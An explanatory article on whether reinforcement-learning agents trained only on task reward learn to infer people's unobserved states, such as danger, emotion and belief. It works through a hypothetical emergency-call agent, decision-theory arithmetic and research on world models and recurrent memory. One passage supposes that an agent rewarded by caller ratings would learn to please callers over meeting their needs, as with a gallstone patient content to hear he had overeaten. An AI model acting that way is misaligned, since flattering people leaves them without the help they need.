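# Inference of people's mental states by reinforcement-learning agents trained only on task reward

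## What the question is, and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for how well things went, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. An agent that serves people is usually scored on finishing a task, not on working out what a person wants, feels, believes or can do. It may learn to work these things out anyway, because knowing them helps with many tasks. Experimenters have only begun to find out whether agents really do this, how they do it, and how an outsider could tell.

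For example, an agent might answer emergency calls. It listens to the caller, asks questions, and then either sends an ambulance or gives advice and ends the call. Its reward depends on how the patient fares and on whether it sent an ambulance unnecessarily. The caller is the agent's principal, meaning the person it acts for. Most callers describe the problem fairly accurately, but some understate it. An agent that takes every caller at their word will serve those callers badly and earn less reward.

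Some callers do understate their symptoms. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) covers 31 calls to a Copenhagen medical hotline about 19 patients. In each case the call-handler had offered neither a visit nor a hospital appointment, but an ambulance took the patient to hospital after a second call within two hours. The researchers noted "talking down symptoms" as one of the patterns in the calls. A man with severe abdominal pain suggested he might be constipated or have eaten too much, but he had a gallstone. In another call, an elderly woman's breathing was audibly affected while the handler advised two paracetamol and a rest. The researchers picked these calls because they had gone wrong, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often callers in general understate their symptoms.

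In the more interesting sense, an agent infers that a caller is in distress if it combines the caller's tone, halting answers and reply to its last question into an internal estimate of how much trouble the caller is in, and if its next question and final decision depend on that estimate. A simpler agent could follow a cue rule, a policy that maps a surface sign straight to an action, such as sending an ambulance if the caller's speech is broken. Tone of voice does carry some evidence. A systematic review, *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, describes one study where dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest most often when the caller was most agitated. But the review also found that callers are generally calm and that a calm caller can give a dispatcher false reassurance, so a cue rule fails for people who play their trouble down.

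The example is hypothetical. After a newspaper reported that New Orleans would use AI to answer emergency calls, Karl Fasold, the head of the city's 911 agency, replied in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the agency's tool handles only calls from within 200 metres of an already reported car crash, and only when every human call-taker is busy. Government Technology reports that a "voice AI agent" answers the sheriff's non-emergency line in San Diego County, while trained humans still take the emergency calls.

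### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (the latest stretch of the call), chooses an action (a question, some advice, an ambulance) and collects a reward, which for most of a call is zero. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what the agent has to go on. The state is the full situation, everything that bears on what happens next. In the simplest version, which *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) sets out, the agent sees the state itself, and the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

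$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The emergency-call agent does not see the state, a situation called partial observability. "I've got a bit of a stomach ache" may come from someone with indigestion or from someone having a heart attack, and a policy that looks only at the current observation has to treat the two alike. Only the rest of the call could distinguish the two callers, so the agent needs some record of it. *Stable Hadamard Memory* (2024) writes this record as $M_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, a function of everything the agent has observed, done and received so far, and the policy chooses actions from $M_t$ instead of from the latest observation. A recurrent network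 keeps the record as a fixed-size list of numbers, its memory, and at each step computes a new list from the old one and the new observation. The designers choose the length of the list but not what its numbers stand for.

Training settles that, and it is worth seeing how little training has to go on. One standard method adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ along this gradient, which *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) gives in its background section:

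$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the return the agent can expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The formula makes an action more probable in proportion to how well things go after it. Under partial observability, the policy uses the memory instead of $s_t$. The formula has no term for the caller, so the caller's condition reaches the network only through $Q$, by changing the return the agent can expect from its actions.

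This kind of training is model-free, which means that the agent does not learn a simulator of its surroundings to plan with. The term describes the training method and leaves open what information ends up inside the network. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, cite earlier work on navigation agents without sight, whose memories came to hold something like a map although they were not trained to build one. They ask whether an agent can likewise form a model of a partner, meaning someone who shares the task but does not give the agent its instructions.

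Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity, such as how ill the caller really was, from the network's internal activity. They train the probe after the agent has been trained, and leave the agent unchanged. If the probe predicts well on calls it did not learn from, the activity carries information about that quantity, though the agent may not be using it.

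### Theory of mind

The agent might be acquiring what psychologists call a theory of mind, a term that comes from work on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever assumes them can use them to predict behaviour.

Their evidence came from Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her videotapes of a man in a cage failing to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. Then they offered her two photographs, one of which showed him solving the problem. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the one problem that required removing cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that she thought the man wanted the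 bananas and knew how to get them, but they acknowledged that the result did not settle the question. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have chosen what she herself would do in his place. They called the second possibility the empathy view and suggested that it would gain support if her choices did not depend on who the actor was. The worry about familiar sequences applies almost equally to the emergency-call agent, which could have learned only that certain sounds precede certain outcomes.

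The false-belief test is a stricter test of theory of mind. A character sees where an object is and leaves, and someone moves the object while she is away. The child must say where she will look for it when she returns. A child who names the old location, rather than the object's true location, has kept the character's belief separate from the facts. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, note that children master the task at around age four. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* cites two criteria that the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti set for any test of theory of mind: it must require attributing a mental state to somebody and keeping that state distinct from one's own. False-belief tasks meet both criteria, but many other tasks described as theory-of-mind tests do not.

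### Skill, need, emotion and belief

An unobserved state is any fact about a person that the agent cannot see directly. The emergency-call agent faces several kinds at once.

- Skill is what the person can do. Could this caller carry out chest compressions if the agent talked her through them?
- A goal is what the person is after, and a need is what would help them whether they are after it or not. A caller may want reassurance and need a surgeon.
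- Emotion is what the person feels. Fear and medical danger often go together, but a terrified caller may have a minor injury, and a dying one may sound composed.
- Belief is what the person takes to be true. A caller who is convinced that he has indigestion understates his trouble sincerely. Another knows it is serious and hates to be a nuisance. They may use the same words.

The experiments so far cover the range of mental states unevenly. In the study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, the unobserved state is skill, in the narrow sense of how many time steps a partner in a cooking game has to wait between actions. Premack and Woodruff's examples of mental states include purpose, knowledge, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking, but not ability. A partner's speed seems more like a physical property, such as the weight of a box, than a thought. An agent could estimate it by something like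 counting, without considering the partner's mind. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* concerns intentions, which it defines as concrete plans (in its task, to cover a particular spot) and distinguishes from the desires those plans serve.

In people, success at inferring one kind of mental state is at best weak evidence of success with the others. Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 young adults a battery of theory-of-mind tests and found that the scores were related, but mostly very weakly. Three of the tests, all of which involve explaining what characters in a story or animation do, loaded on a common factor, so the ability is not entirely fragmented. Another review, *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, covered two popular tests, one of understanding what a speaker means by a non-literal remark and the other of identifying the emotion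 or thought that a photographed pair of eyes expresses. Across 27 samples the average correlation was 0.089, so scores on one test account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. Species also do not acquire all of these abilities together. Thirty years after the work with Sarah, experimenters had solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others are trying to do and what they can see, but none yet that they understand false beliefs.

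Low correlations between people might partly reflect noisy tests, and none of this evidence is about neural networks. But there is a more direct reason to expect a patchwork of separate abilities in an agent trained by reward, which is that the abilities require different computations. The agent can estimate a partner's speed with a running average, but to handle a false belief it has to track what someone has and hasn't seen, separately from what is true. The gradient above favours each computation only where it changes which action is best. If an agent's partners differ in speed but never in what they know, the gradient doesn't favour learning to track their knowledge.

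### What "theory-of-mind-like" claims

Researchers who say a trained agent has something like a theory of mind are, or should be, making a limited claim about information and its effect on behavior. The claim is that the agent picks up evidence about a person's unobserved state, keeps it internally, and acts differently because of it, including with people and in situations it did not encounter in training.

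Such inference does not imply that the agent is conscious. Nor does it imply empathy, either in the everyday sense of feeling with someone or in Premack and Woodruff's sense of asking what one would do in the other's place. The agent could send the ambulance to the right caller with no concern for her beyond the points it earns. It also doesn't need the concept of a belief or of fear. It might only have a number in its memory that rises as a caller's answers get shorter and makes the agent more likely to send an ambulance.

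Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, requires a machine to explain why people act as they do as well as predict what they will do, and to keep revising its models of them throughout its life. An agent trained only on task reward isn't rewarded for explanations, so it could perform very well and still fall well short of that standard. Montgomery and colleagues also note a growing consensus that psychologists' usual definition of "theory of mind" is too vague. It therefore seems better to name a specific mental state and ask whether the agent infers it.

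### What "never rewarded for modelling people" excludes

Task reward scores the outcome of the task and does not score how well the agent describes or predicts a person's unobserved state. Under a strict reading of the condition, the agent also gets no labels of mental states, such as an annotator's note that a caller was frightened. It has no auxiliary objective, which is an extra training target such as predicting the caller's next sentence or another agent's next action. Such an objective would reward the agent for modelling people even where the task did not. Its network also has no module designed specifically to represent someone else.

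Designers who use any of these are doing explicit modelling, which has a large literature. Modelling is implicit when designers use none of these and the network acquires information about a person only because it helps to earn task reward. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* describes this as a side-effect of training on the task.

Training only on task reward still allows several things that a suspicious reader might want to exclude. Most agents learn to predict their own future reward as an aid to training, but people enter that prediction only as far as they affect reward. Designers may also give small rewards for intermediate steps. Early in training, Mon-Williams and colleagues rewarded putting onions in the pot and cooking the soup once it had the right ingredients, neither of which has anything to do with knowing one's partner. Their more consequential choice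 was to give the agent a button that sets its partner's job. Pressing it earns no reward by itself, but the designers included it because it makes a partner's skills well worth knowing. "Spontaneous" in such work means that designers didn't directly train the agent to model other people's mental states, though they may have arranged for such a model to be useful.

The study of intentions is a slightly less clean case. In it, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks. Each acts only on its own observation, but during training the critic, a separate network that estimates returns, receives the observations and actions of all three, including velocities missing from the acting agent's observation. The critic is never given the other agents' destinations as a training target, but it helps shape each agent using information the agent won't have when it acts.

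### Three training histories

The strict condition is easiest to check for a network that starts with random weights and learns only from task reward, like the agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues. Such a network has no information about anyone before training, so if a probe later finds information about a partner's skill in its memory, that information must have come from the task.

Now suppose that the emergency-call agent's score is a rating that the caller gives before hanging up. The designers have still supplied no labels, no auxiliary objective and no dedicated module. But the score now depends on what the caller hoped for, how she feels and what she believes about her own condition, so nearly anything the agent can learn about her mind may help it get a better rating. This gives the agent more reason to model people than a score based on task outcomes would. However, an agent that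 learns from approval has reason to find out what will satisfy callers, which only partly overlaps with what they need. The man with the gallstone, for example, might have been content to hear that he had eaten too much.

Language models are the least pure case of agents trained only on task reward, because before any reinforcement learning they have learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing. In that writing, people say they are frightened, hide their fear, and discuss why others do so. It contains millions of labels of mental states, and predicting the next word of a conversation comes close to being the auxiliary objective that the strict condition forbids. Researchers dispute how well the resulting models understand minds. Cuzzolin reports that most authors reach sceptical conclusions, and cites a finding that trivial changes to standard tests made models fail, though some of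 this testing was on systems as old as GPT-4o and LLaMA 2. The order of training matters more than this dispute for working out what reward teaches. If a language model registers a caller's fear after reinforcement learning, it may have done so before, and only a comparison with the same model at the earlier stage can show whether the reward was responsible.

Many chat assistants combine the last two histories, since they start from human text and then learn from people's ratings. A real emergency-call agent would almost certainly start from a language model too, because it has to understand speech. The agent that learns from scratch is a deliberate simplification. Anything it knows about callers, it must have learned because that knowledge increased its reward.

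## When task reward makes a person's state worth inferring

Knowing something about a caller can raise the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does. Decision theorists call the size of that gain the value of information. It is the best return the agent can expect if it acts on some evidence, minus the best it can expect without the evidence. Write $z$ for the caller's unobserved state, $x$ for what the agent hears, and $R(a,z)$ for the return from action $a$ when the state is $z$. Then

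$$\mathrm{VoI}(x)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,z)\mid x\big]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,z)\big]$$

In the first term, the agent hears $x$ and then picks the best action for callers who sound like that. In the second, it must pick one action for all callers. The value is never negative, because an agent that hears $x$ can ignore it. It is zero if the same action is best for every $z$, or if $x$ is equally likely for every $z$. So reward gives the agent a reason to work out $z$ only if the best action differs across values of $z$ and the agent's observations carry evidence about $z$.

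### The emergency call in numbers

Suppose that 20% of callers are in danger they haven't mentioned. The agent can go through its standard questions or dispatch an ambulance at once, with these returns:

| | Caller in danger | Caller not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the standard questions | 0 | 10 |
| Dispatch at once | 10 | 6 |

An agent that can't tell callers apart has to treat them all alike. Asking everyone the standard questions earns $0.2\times 0+0.8\times 10=8$ on average, and sending everyone an ambulance earns $0.2\times 10+0.8\times 6=6.8$, so its best return is 8. An agent that always knew who was in danger would earn 10 on every call, so skill at reading callers can add at most 2 points per call.

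Now suppose that speech is broken in 80% of dangerous calls and 10% of the others. The agent then hears broken speech in 24% of calls (16% dangerous and 8% not), so

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{broken speech})=\frac{0.16}{0.24}=\frac{2}{3}$$

If the probability of danger is $p$, dispatching earns $10p+6(1-p)$ and asking earns $10(1-p)$. Dispatching is better when $p$ is above $2/7$, or about 29%. Broken speech raises the probability from 20% to 67%, well past the threshold, and fluent speech lowers it to about 5%. The agent should therefore dispatch when speech is broken and ask otherwise, which earns

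$$0.16\times 10+0.08\times 6+0.04\times 0+0.72\times 10=9.28$$

The evidence is worth 1.28 points a call. If the agent had to ask an extra question to hear the caller speak at length, asking would be worthwhile as long as the delay reduced the reward by less than that.

Changing a single payoff can remove this value. Suppose the standard questions do little for callers who aren't in danger, and earn 5 instead of 10. Dispatching is now better for both kinds of caller, so always dispatching earns 6.8 on average, the same as an agent with perfect knowledge would earn. Broken speech is as informative as before, but the information can no longer increase the reward. An agent trained on these payoffs could perform optimally without learning anything about who is in danger.

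Evidence can also be too weak to change the agent's best action. Under the original payoffs, if speech were broken in 30% of dangerous calls and 20% of the others, hearing broken speech would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 27%. That is just short of the threshold, so the agent should ask its standard questions whatever it hears. Such evidence is useful only when combined with other evidence.

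Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the same idea to variables the agent can't observe, checking whether its best attainable return would rise if it could see the variable before deciding. They also prove that, for tasks with a single decision, a diagram of what causes what is enough to rule out any variable that has no remaining statistical connection to the outcome, given what the agent already observes. A designer could use this test before training to find out which facts about callers the agent might have reason to infer.

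### A cue rule earns the same reward

The agent above earned 9.28 by working out a probability and comparing it with a threshold. An agent that follows the cue rule "dispatch if speech is broken" sends ambulances to exactly the same callers, so it also earns 9.28. The training gradient depends only on actions and their returns, so it does not favor the inference over the cue rule.

This holds well beyond the example. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which is about agents that do machine-learning work, proves that a model's prediction can't support a better decision than its inputs already do, because the prediction is a function of those inputs. The emergency-call agent likewise computes any estimate of danger from what it has heard, so some rule that maps sounds directly to actions must do equally well. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models,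 makes the related point that an agent's policy doesn't necessarily need a model of other agents.

Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades partly from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, so the best predictions can respond to race even though the predictor never receives it. Both emergency-call agents respond to danger in this sense, through broken speech. If an evaluator found that ambulances went mostly to callers in danger, this would show that the agent responds to danger, but not that it estimates danger.

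The equivalence may not extend to networks of the same size, though, because the theorem in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* only compares rules that see the same information. The cue rule that matches an inference might be too long for a network to store or take too many calls to learn.

### Tasks that favour an inference

One such task replaces a single strong cue with several weak ones. Suppose there are five signs, such as a long pause or a reply that doesn't answer the question, and each appears independently in 60% of dangerous calls and 30% of other calls. A rule that uses only one sign earns 8.24, barely more than ignoring the caller. The best policy dispatches if at least three signs appear, and it earns 8.84. To follow it, the agent has to count the signs during the call, and this count determines the probability of danger. With five signs, a network could store the right action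 for each of the 32 combinations, so this policy could reasonably be called a longer cue rule. But twenty signs have over a million combinations, and a running total is far easier to learn than an action for each.

The meaning of a cue can also depend on context. Suppose half of all callers are terrified, whether or not they are in danger, and terrified people always speak brokenly. The other half speak as in the original example. The simple cue rule now earns 8.04, because it sends an ambulance to every terrified caller. An agent that could recognise terror would discount broken speech in those callers and earn 8.64. Recognising terror is worth up to 0.6 points a call because terror offers another explanation for broken speech. An agent might therefore have reason to infer an emotion that its designers never scored and that affects neither the likelihood of danger nor the patient's outcome.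 With only one such complication, a slightly longer rule ("dispatch if speech is broken and the caller isn't screaming") might do nearly as well, but more contexts would require more exceptions.

A third kind of task has many decisions that depend on the same state. The emergency-call agent also has to decide whether to believe "I'm fine", whether to stay on the line and whether to ring back in half an hour. An agent that relies on cue rules has to learn a separate rule for each decision from that decision's rewards. An agent that estimates danger can use the estimate for all of them and improve it with the rewards from every decision. The decisions probably also have different thresholds. Ringing back might be worthwhile at a 5% chance of danger, while sending an ambulance is worthwhile only at 29% or more. If the ambulance were the only decision, remembering a single yes or no would earn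 as much reward as remembering the exact probability, but with several thresholds a graded estimate is worth having.

This may be part of why Mon-Williams and colleagues found stronger modelling when agents could influence their partners, since that influence adds decisions that depend on the partner. Experimenters can also use these differences between tasks to design behavioural tests that distinguish a cue rule from an inference.

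Evolutionary models offer some loosely related evidence. Lenaerts and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), modelled a population in which only some strategies reason about other players' beliefs. These strategies prevailed only when players were imperfectly rational and uncertain about higher future gains. Selection on payoffs can therefore favour theory of mind, but the researchers say that the conditions for this are not yet understood in general.

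### Theorems about what capable agents must contain

Some theorists have tried to prove the stronger claim that any agent that performs well enough across a broad enough range of tasks must contain a model of its world. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), often cited for this claim, establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. That function could be trivial, such as one that prescribes the same action in every state.

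Richens and Everitt instead consider agents that adapt to change. They describe a task as a diagram of causes, only some of which the agent observes. They suppose that the agent makes optimal decisions after any of a large family of changes to those causes, provided it knows which change has happened. For almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its reward, including what it can't observe. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions yield an approximation whose error is roughly proportional to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that some changes to the environment alter the best decision, and that the decision doesn't affect the causes that influence reward.

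The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches actions, and the emergency-call example can show how this works on a small scale. Suppose we tell the agent, before it hears anyone speak, that a gas leak has put a fraction $q$ of callers in danger, regardless of their previous condition. If the usual rate of danger is $p$, the new rate is $q+(1-q)p$, and an optimal agent switches from asking to dispatching when this reaches $2/7$. An outsider who knows the payoffs and sees the switch at $q=3/28$ can calculate that $p$ is 20%, so the agent's policy must have contained that figure.

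A fixed cue rule can't meet the theorem's condition. Suppose that one winter, colds caused broken speech in 60% of the callers who weren't in danger. The rule "dispatch if speech is broken" would then earn 7.68, which is less than an agent would earn by ignoring speech. An agent that understood why people's speech was broken would go back to asking everyone the standard questions and earn 8.

This theorem extends to unobserved facts about people. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and has to adjust without experimenting on them. A caller's fear or mistaken belief could appear in the diagram just as a disease could. But the theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which ordinary training on one population of callers doesn't demand. The original theorem also excludes cases like this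 one, where the agent's questions affect what the caller does next. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended it to sequential decisions of that kind.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, rules that stay the same, and a route from every state to every other, and the agent sees its state in full. The agent accepts any goal made up of at most $n$ stages, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Then an outsider can recover an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices, with

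$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals, such as making a transition happen at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, which shows which one it treats as more likely. For an optimal agent and a transition with probability one half, the error is at most 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and 0.05 when $n$ is 201. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no such model.

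The emergency-call agent falls outside this theorem because it can't see the caller's condition. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what such an agent would have to learn about variables it can't observe. They also note that their proof shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state, as long as their goals refer to the real state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. When designers score an emergency-call agent on how the patient fares, they are closer to giving it a goal about the real state, whereas a score computed from the transcript is closer to a goal about observations.

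### How close the theorems come to a caller

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines what agents must remember to bet well on future observations, such as whether a caller will collapse within ten minutes. Two callers may have just said the same words, even though earlier parts of their calls make collapse likely for one and unlikely for the other. An agent whose memory is identical for both must bet the same way on both. If the chances of collapse are 2/3 and 1/19, matching the probabilities of danger after broken and fluent speech, the agent loses on average at least a quarter of the achievable success. An agent that performs well on such bets therefore cannot have the same memory for both callers.

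How much detail the memory needs depends on the bets. Nayebi proves that even perfect yes-or-no betting doesn't generally reveal the underlying probabilities, since the agent only needs to know which side of 50% they fall on. Bets against a range of known odds do reveal them, with a typical error of at most 0.05 if there are ten evenly spaced odds and the agent makes no mistakes. Decisions with different thresholds have the same effect. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

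Yamin and colleagues come closest to the case of a caller in hidden danger. In their setting, an unobserved condition holds throughout an episode and affects the results of the agent's actions. Suppose two conditions call for different actions at the same observed state, and any wrong action loses at least some minimum amount of reward. An agent that performs nearly as well as possible under both conditions must then have statistically different memory contents in the two. If one action is good enough in both, the theorem does not require the memory contents to differ.

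"Nearly as well as possible" is a demanding standard, because the comparison is with an agent suited to the actual condition. With the original payoffs and no discounting, the agent must lose less than 2 points relative to an agent with full knowledge, both in dangerous calls and in the others. The agent that dispatches on broken speech narrowly fails, because it averages 8 in dangerous calls, where an agent with full knowledge earns 10. Even an agent that meets the standard might not estimate danger. A memory that recorded only whether the caller had spoken brokenly earlier would also differ between dangerous calls and the rest.

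In all of these theorems, the caller is just another part of the environment. An agent might have to keep information about a caller's mistaken belief because the belief affects what happens next, as a fault in a machine would, but the agent could do this without distinguishing beliefs from other hidden causes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives separate formal definitions for models of environments and models of agents, but leaves the case of one agent considering another to future work.

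The theorems also assume an agent that already performs well, and don't show that training would produce one. Richens and Everitt warn that a simple reward signal may not be enough, because an agent can't learn a model that its training data don't determine. If nobody finds out what happened to callers who received only advice from the emergency-call agent, the reward for those calls can't reflect whether the callers were in danger, and the agent can't learn from it which of them needed an ambulance.

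## How a network's memory comes to carry a belief about someone

Suppose that, in training, the emergency-call agent can learn to infer danger only from callers' hesitations. Before each reply, a caller in danger hesitates with probability 0.6 and any other caller with probability 0.5, whether or not they hesitated before earlier replies. A hesitation is 1.2 times as likely from a caller in danger as from any other caller (0.6/0.5), and a reply without hesitation is 0.8 times as likely (0.4/0.5).

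The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. Since 20% of callers are in danger, the odds start at 0.25. With the original payoffs, the agent should dispatch once the odds pass 0.4, or a probability of 2/7. Each hesitation multiplies the odds by 1.2.

| Hesitations, with no fluent replies | Odds of danger | Best action |
|---|---|---|
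| 0 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.36 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.432 | Dispatch |

A policy that uses only the latest reply never reaches odds above 0.30, so its best option is to ask everyone the standard questions and earn 8 points a call. An agent that adds up the evidence across replies earns 8.03 if it decides after three replies and 8.41 if it decides after twenty, assuming waiting does not reduce the reward.

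### The belief update

Multiplying the odds by 1.2 is a simple case of updating a belief, which here means a probability distribution over unobserved states given everything observed so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the general rule, which for a finite number of states is

$$b_t(s')=\frac{O(o_t\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o_t\mid s'')\sum_s T(s''\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)}$$

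$T$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ after the agent's last action, and $O$ is the probability of the new observation in state $s'$. The sum over $s$ uses the old belief to predict the new state, $O$ reweights that prediction by the new evidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

So far the caller's condition has stayed the same throughout the call, so the update has involved only reweighting. Suppose a caller who is not in danger has a 2% chance of getting into danger before each reply. A belief of 20% would then rise to 21.6% before the agent heard anything, and a hesitation would raise it to 24.8%. Because $T$ depends on the agent's action, the rule also covers callers who calm down when the agent reassures them.

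Once the agent has the belief, it can discard everything else about the call so far, because what happens next depends on the caller's actual state and what the agent does, not on how the call reached that point. If two calls leave the agent with the same belief, any plan has the same chances of success in both, and the same plan is best. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. This holds only if the state includes everything about the caller and the call that affects what happens next. If some callers stammer, for example, the belief has to cover stammering as well as danger.

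A sufficient summary can take forms other than a probability. For example, the agent could keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 9 with each hesitation and falls by 11 with each fluent reply, and dispatch when the score exceeds 23. In any call with up to fifty fluent replies, this rule gives exactly the same decisions as the odds. A recurrent network could store the score in a single number in its memory or spread it over many.

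The agent is not told the relevant probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The exact belief also requires too much computation in realistic tasks, so, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, deep reinforcement learning relies on a learned summary of the history instead.

### From reward to memory

After each reply $x_t$, the network updates its memory to $M_t=g_\phi(M_{t-1},x_t)$ and draws an action from the policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid M_t)$. Reward arrives at the end of the call. The parameters $\phi$ determine what the memory keeps, and policy-gradient training changes them along

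$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q_t\;\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid M_t)}{\partial M_t}\;\frac{dM_t}{d\phi}\right]$$

$$\frac{dM_t}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial g_\phi}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial M_t}{\partial M_{t-1}}\,\frac{dM_{t-1}}{d\phi}$$

$Q_t$ is the expected return, as before. The next factor measures how a small change in the memory would alter the probability of that action. If the action doesn't depend on some part of the memory, this factor is zero there, and reward can't shape that part directly. The last factor measures how the parameters affect the memory. The second equation computes this one step at a time, through every earlier memory in the call.

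Suppose the agent hears three hesitations, happens to dispatch, and the patient turns out to be in danger. The training update makes dispatching more likely when the memory is in that state. It also changes $\phi$ so that three hesitations push the memory further in the direction that favours dispatching. Credit reaches the first hesitation through two intermediate updates of the memory. Over longer stretches this credit can fade. If each step shrinks it by a tenth, about 0.5% is left after fifty steps. Gated networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, have components that help preserve information over long gaps, and most of the experiments below use these networks.

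If the agent also learns to predict its own return from the same memory, reward can influence $\phi$ through that prediction as well as through the agent's actions.

### How Bayes' rule gets in

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network can acquire Bayes' rule without being told it. Each training episode starts with a random draw of some fact, and the network's memory returns to a fixed starting point. The network never sees the fact, but its score depends on it. The network can improve its average score only by using what it has observed during the episode, and among episodes with the same history, the possible facts occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule.

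In 10,000 emergency calls, for example, about 432 dangerous ones and 1,000 others would begin with three hesitations. The agent can't tell these 1,432 calls apart. Dispatching in all of them earns 7.21 on average and asking earns 6.98, so training favours dispatching. The 30% chance of danger that justifies this choice is the share of dangerous calls in the group.

The result depends on strong conditions. For prediction, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the network must be able to express the ideal solution and that training must fully converge. Decision-making is harder because the agent's policy determines what data it gets. An agent that always dispatches after the first reply never hears a third, so it can't learn what three hesitations mean. Ortega and colleagues therefore combine learning from experience with a policy that starts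 out random and gradually settles.

They also trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict the tosses of a coin of unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so it should be in the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads. When plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory closely resembled the grid of counts expected in theory. But they scored this network on its predictions, not on its success at a task.

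### Experiments with levers, mazes and houses

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten tasks scored agents on their predictions, and the other four scored them only on reward. In those four, an agent pulls one of two levers 20 times, and the levers' reward rates change from episode to episode. When each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, the optimal player only has to remember how many times each lever has given a reward and how many times it hasn't. Trained LSTMs earned almost the same reward as the optimal player.

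To compare the two players' internal workings, the researchers then gave both the same history, trained a small network to translate one player's internal state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating the LSTM's memory into the optimal player's state worked well, so the memory contained the relevant statistics. The reverse often worked less well, probably because the LSTM also keeps distinctions that the optimal player discards, such as the order of results.

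In the lever tasks, Mikulik and colleagues passed gradients back through only five steps at a time, although each episode lasted twenty. This may have been enough because a running count uses the same update at every step, so a network that learns to add up results over five steps can keep adding. That is encouraging for the hesitation example, but a single revealing remark at the start of a long call would be harder to learn from.

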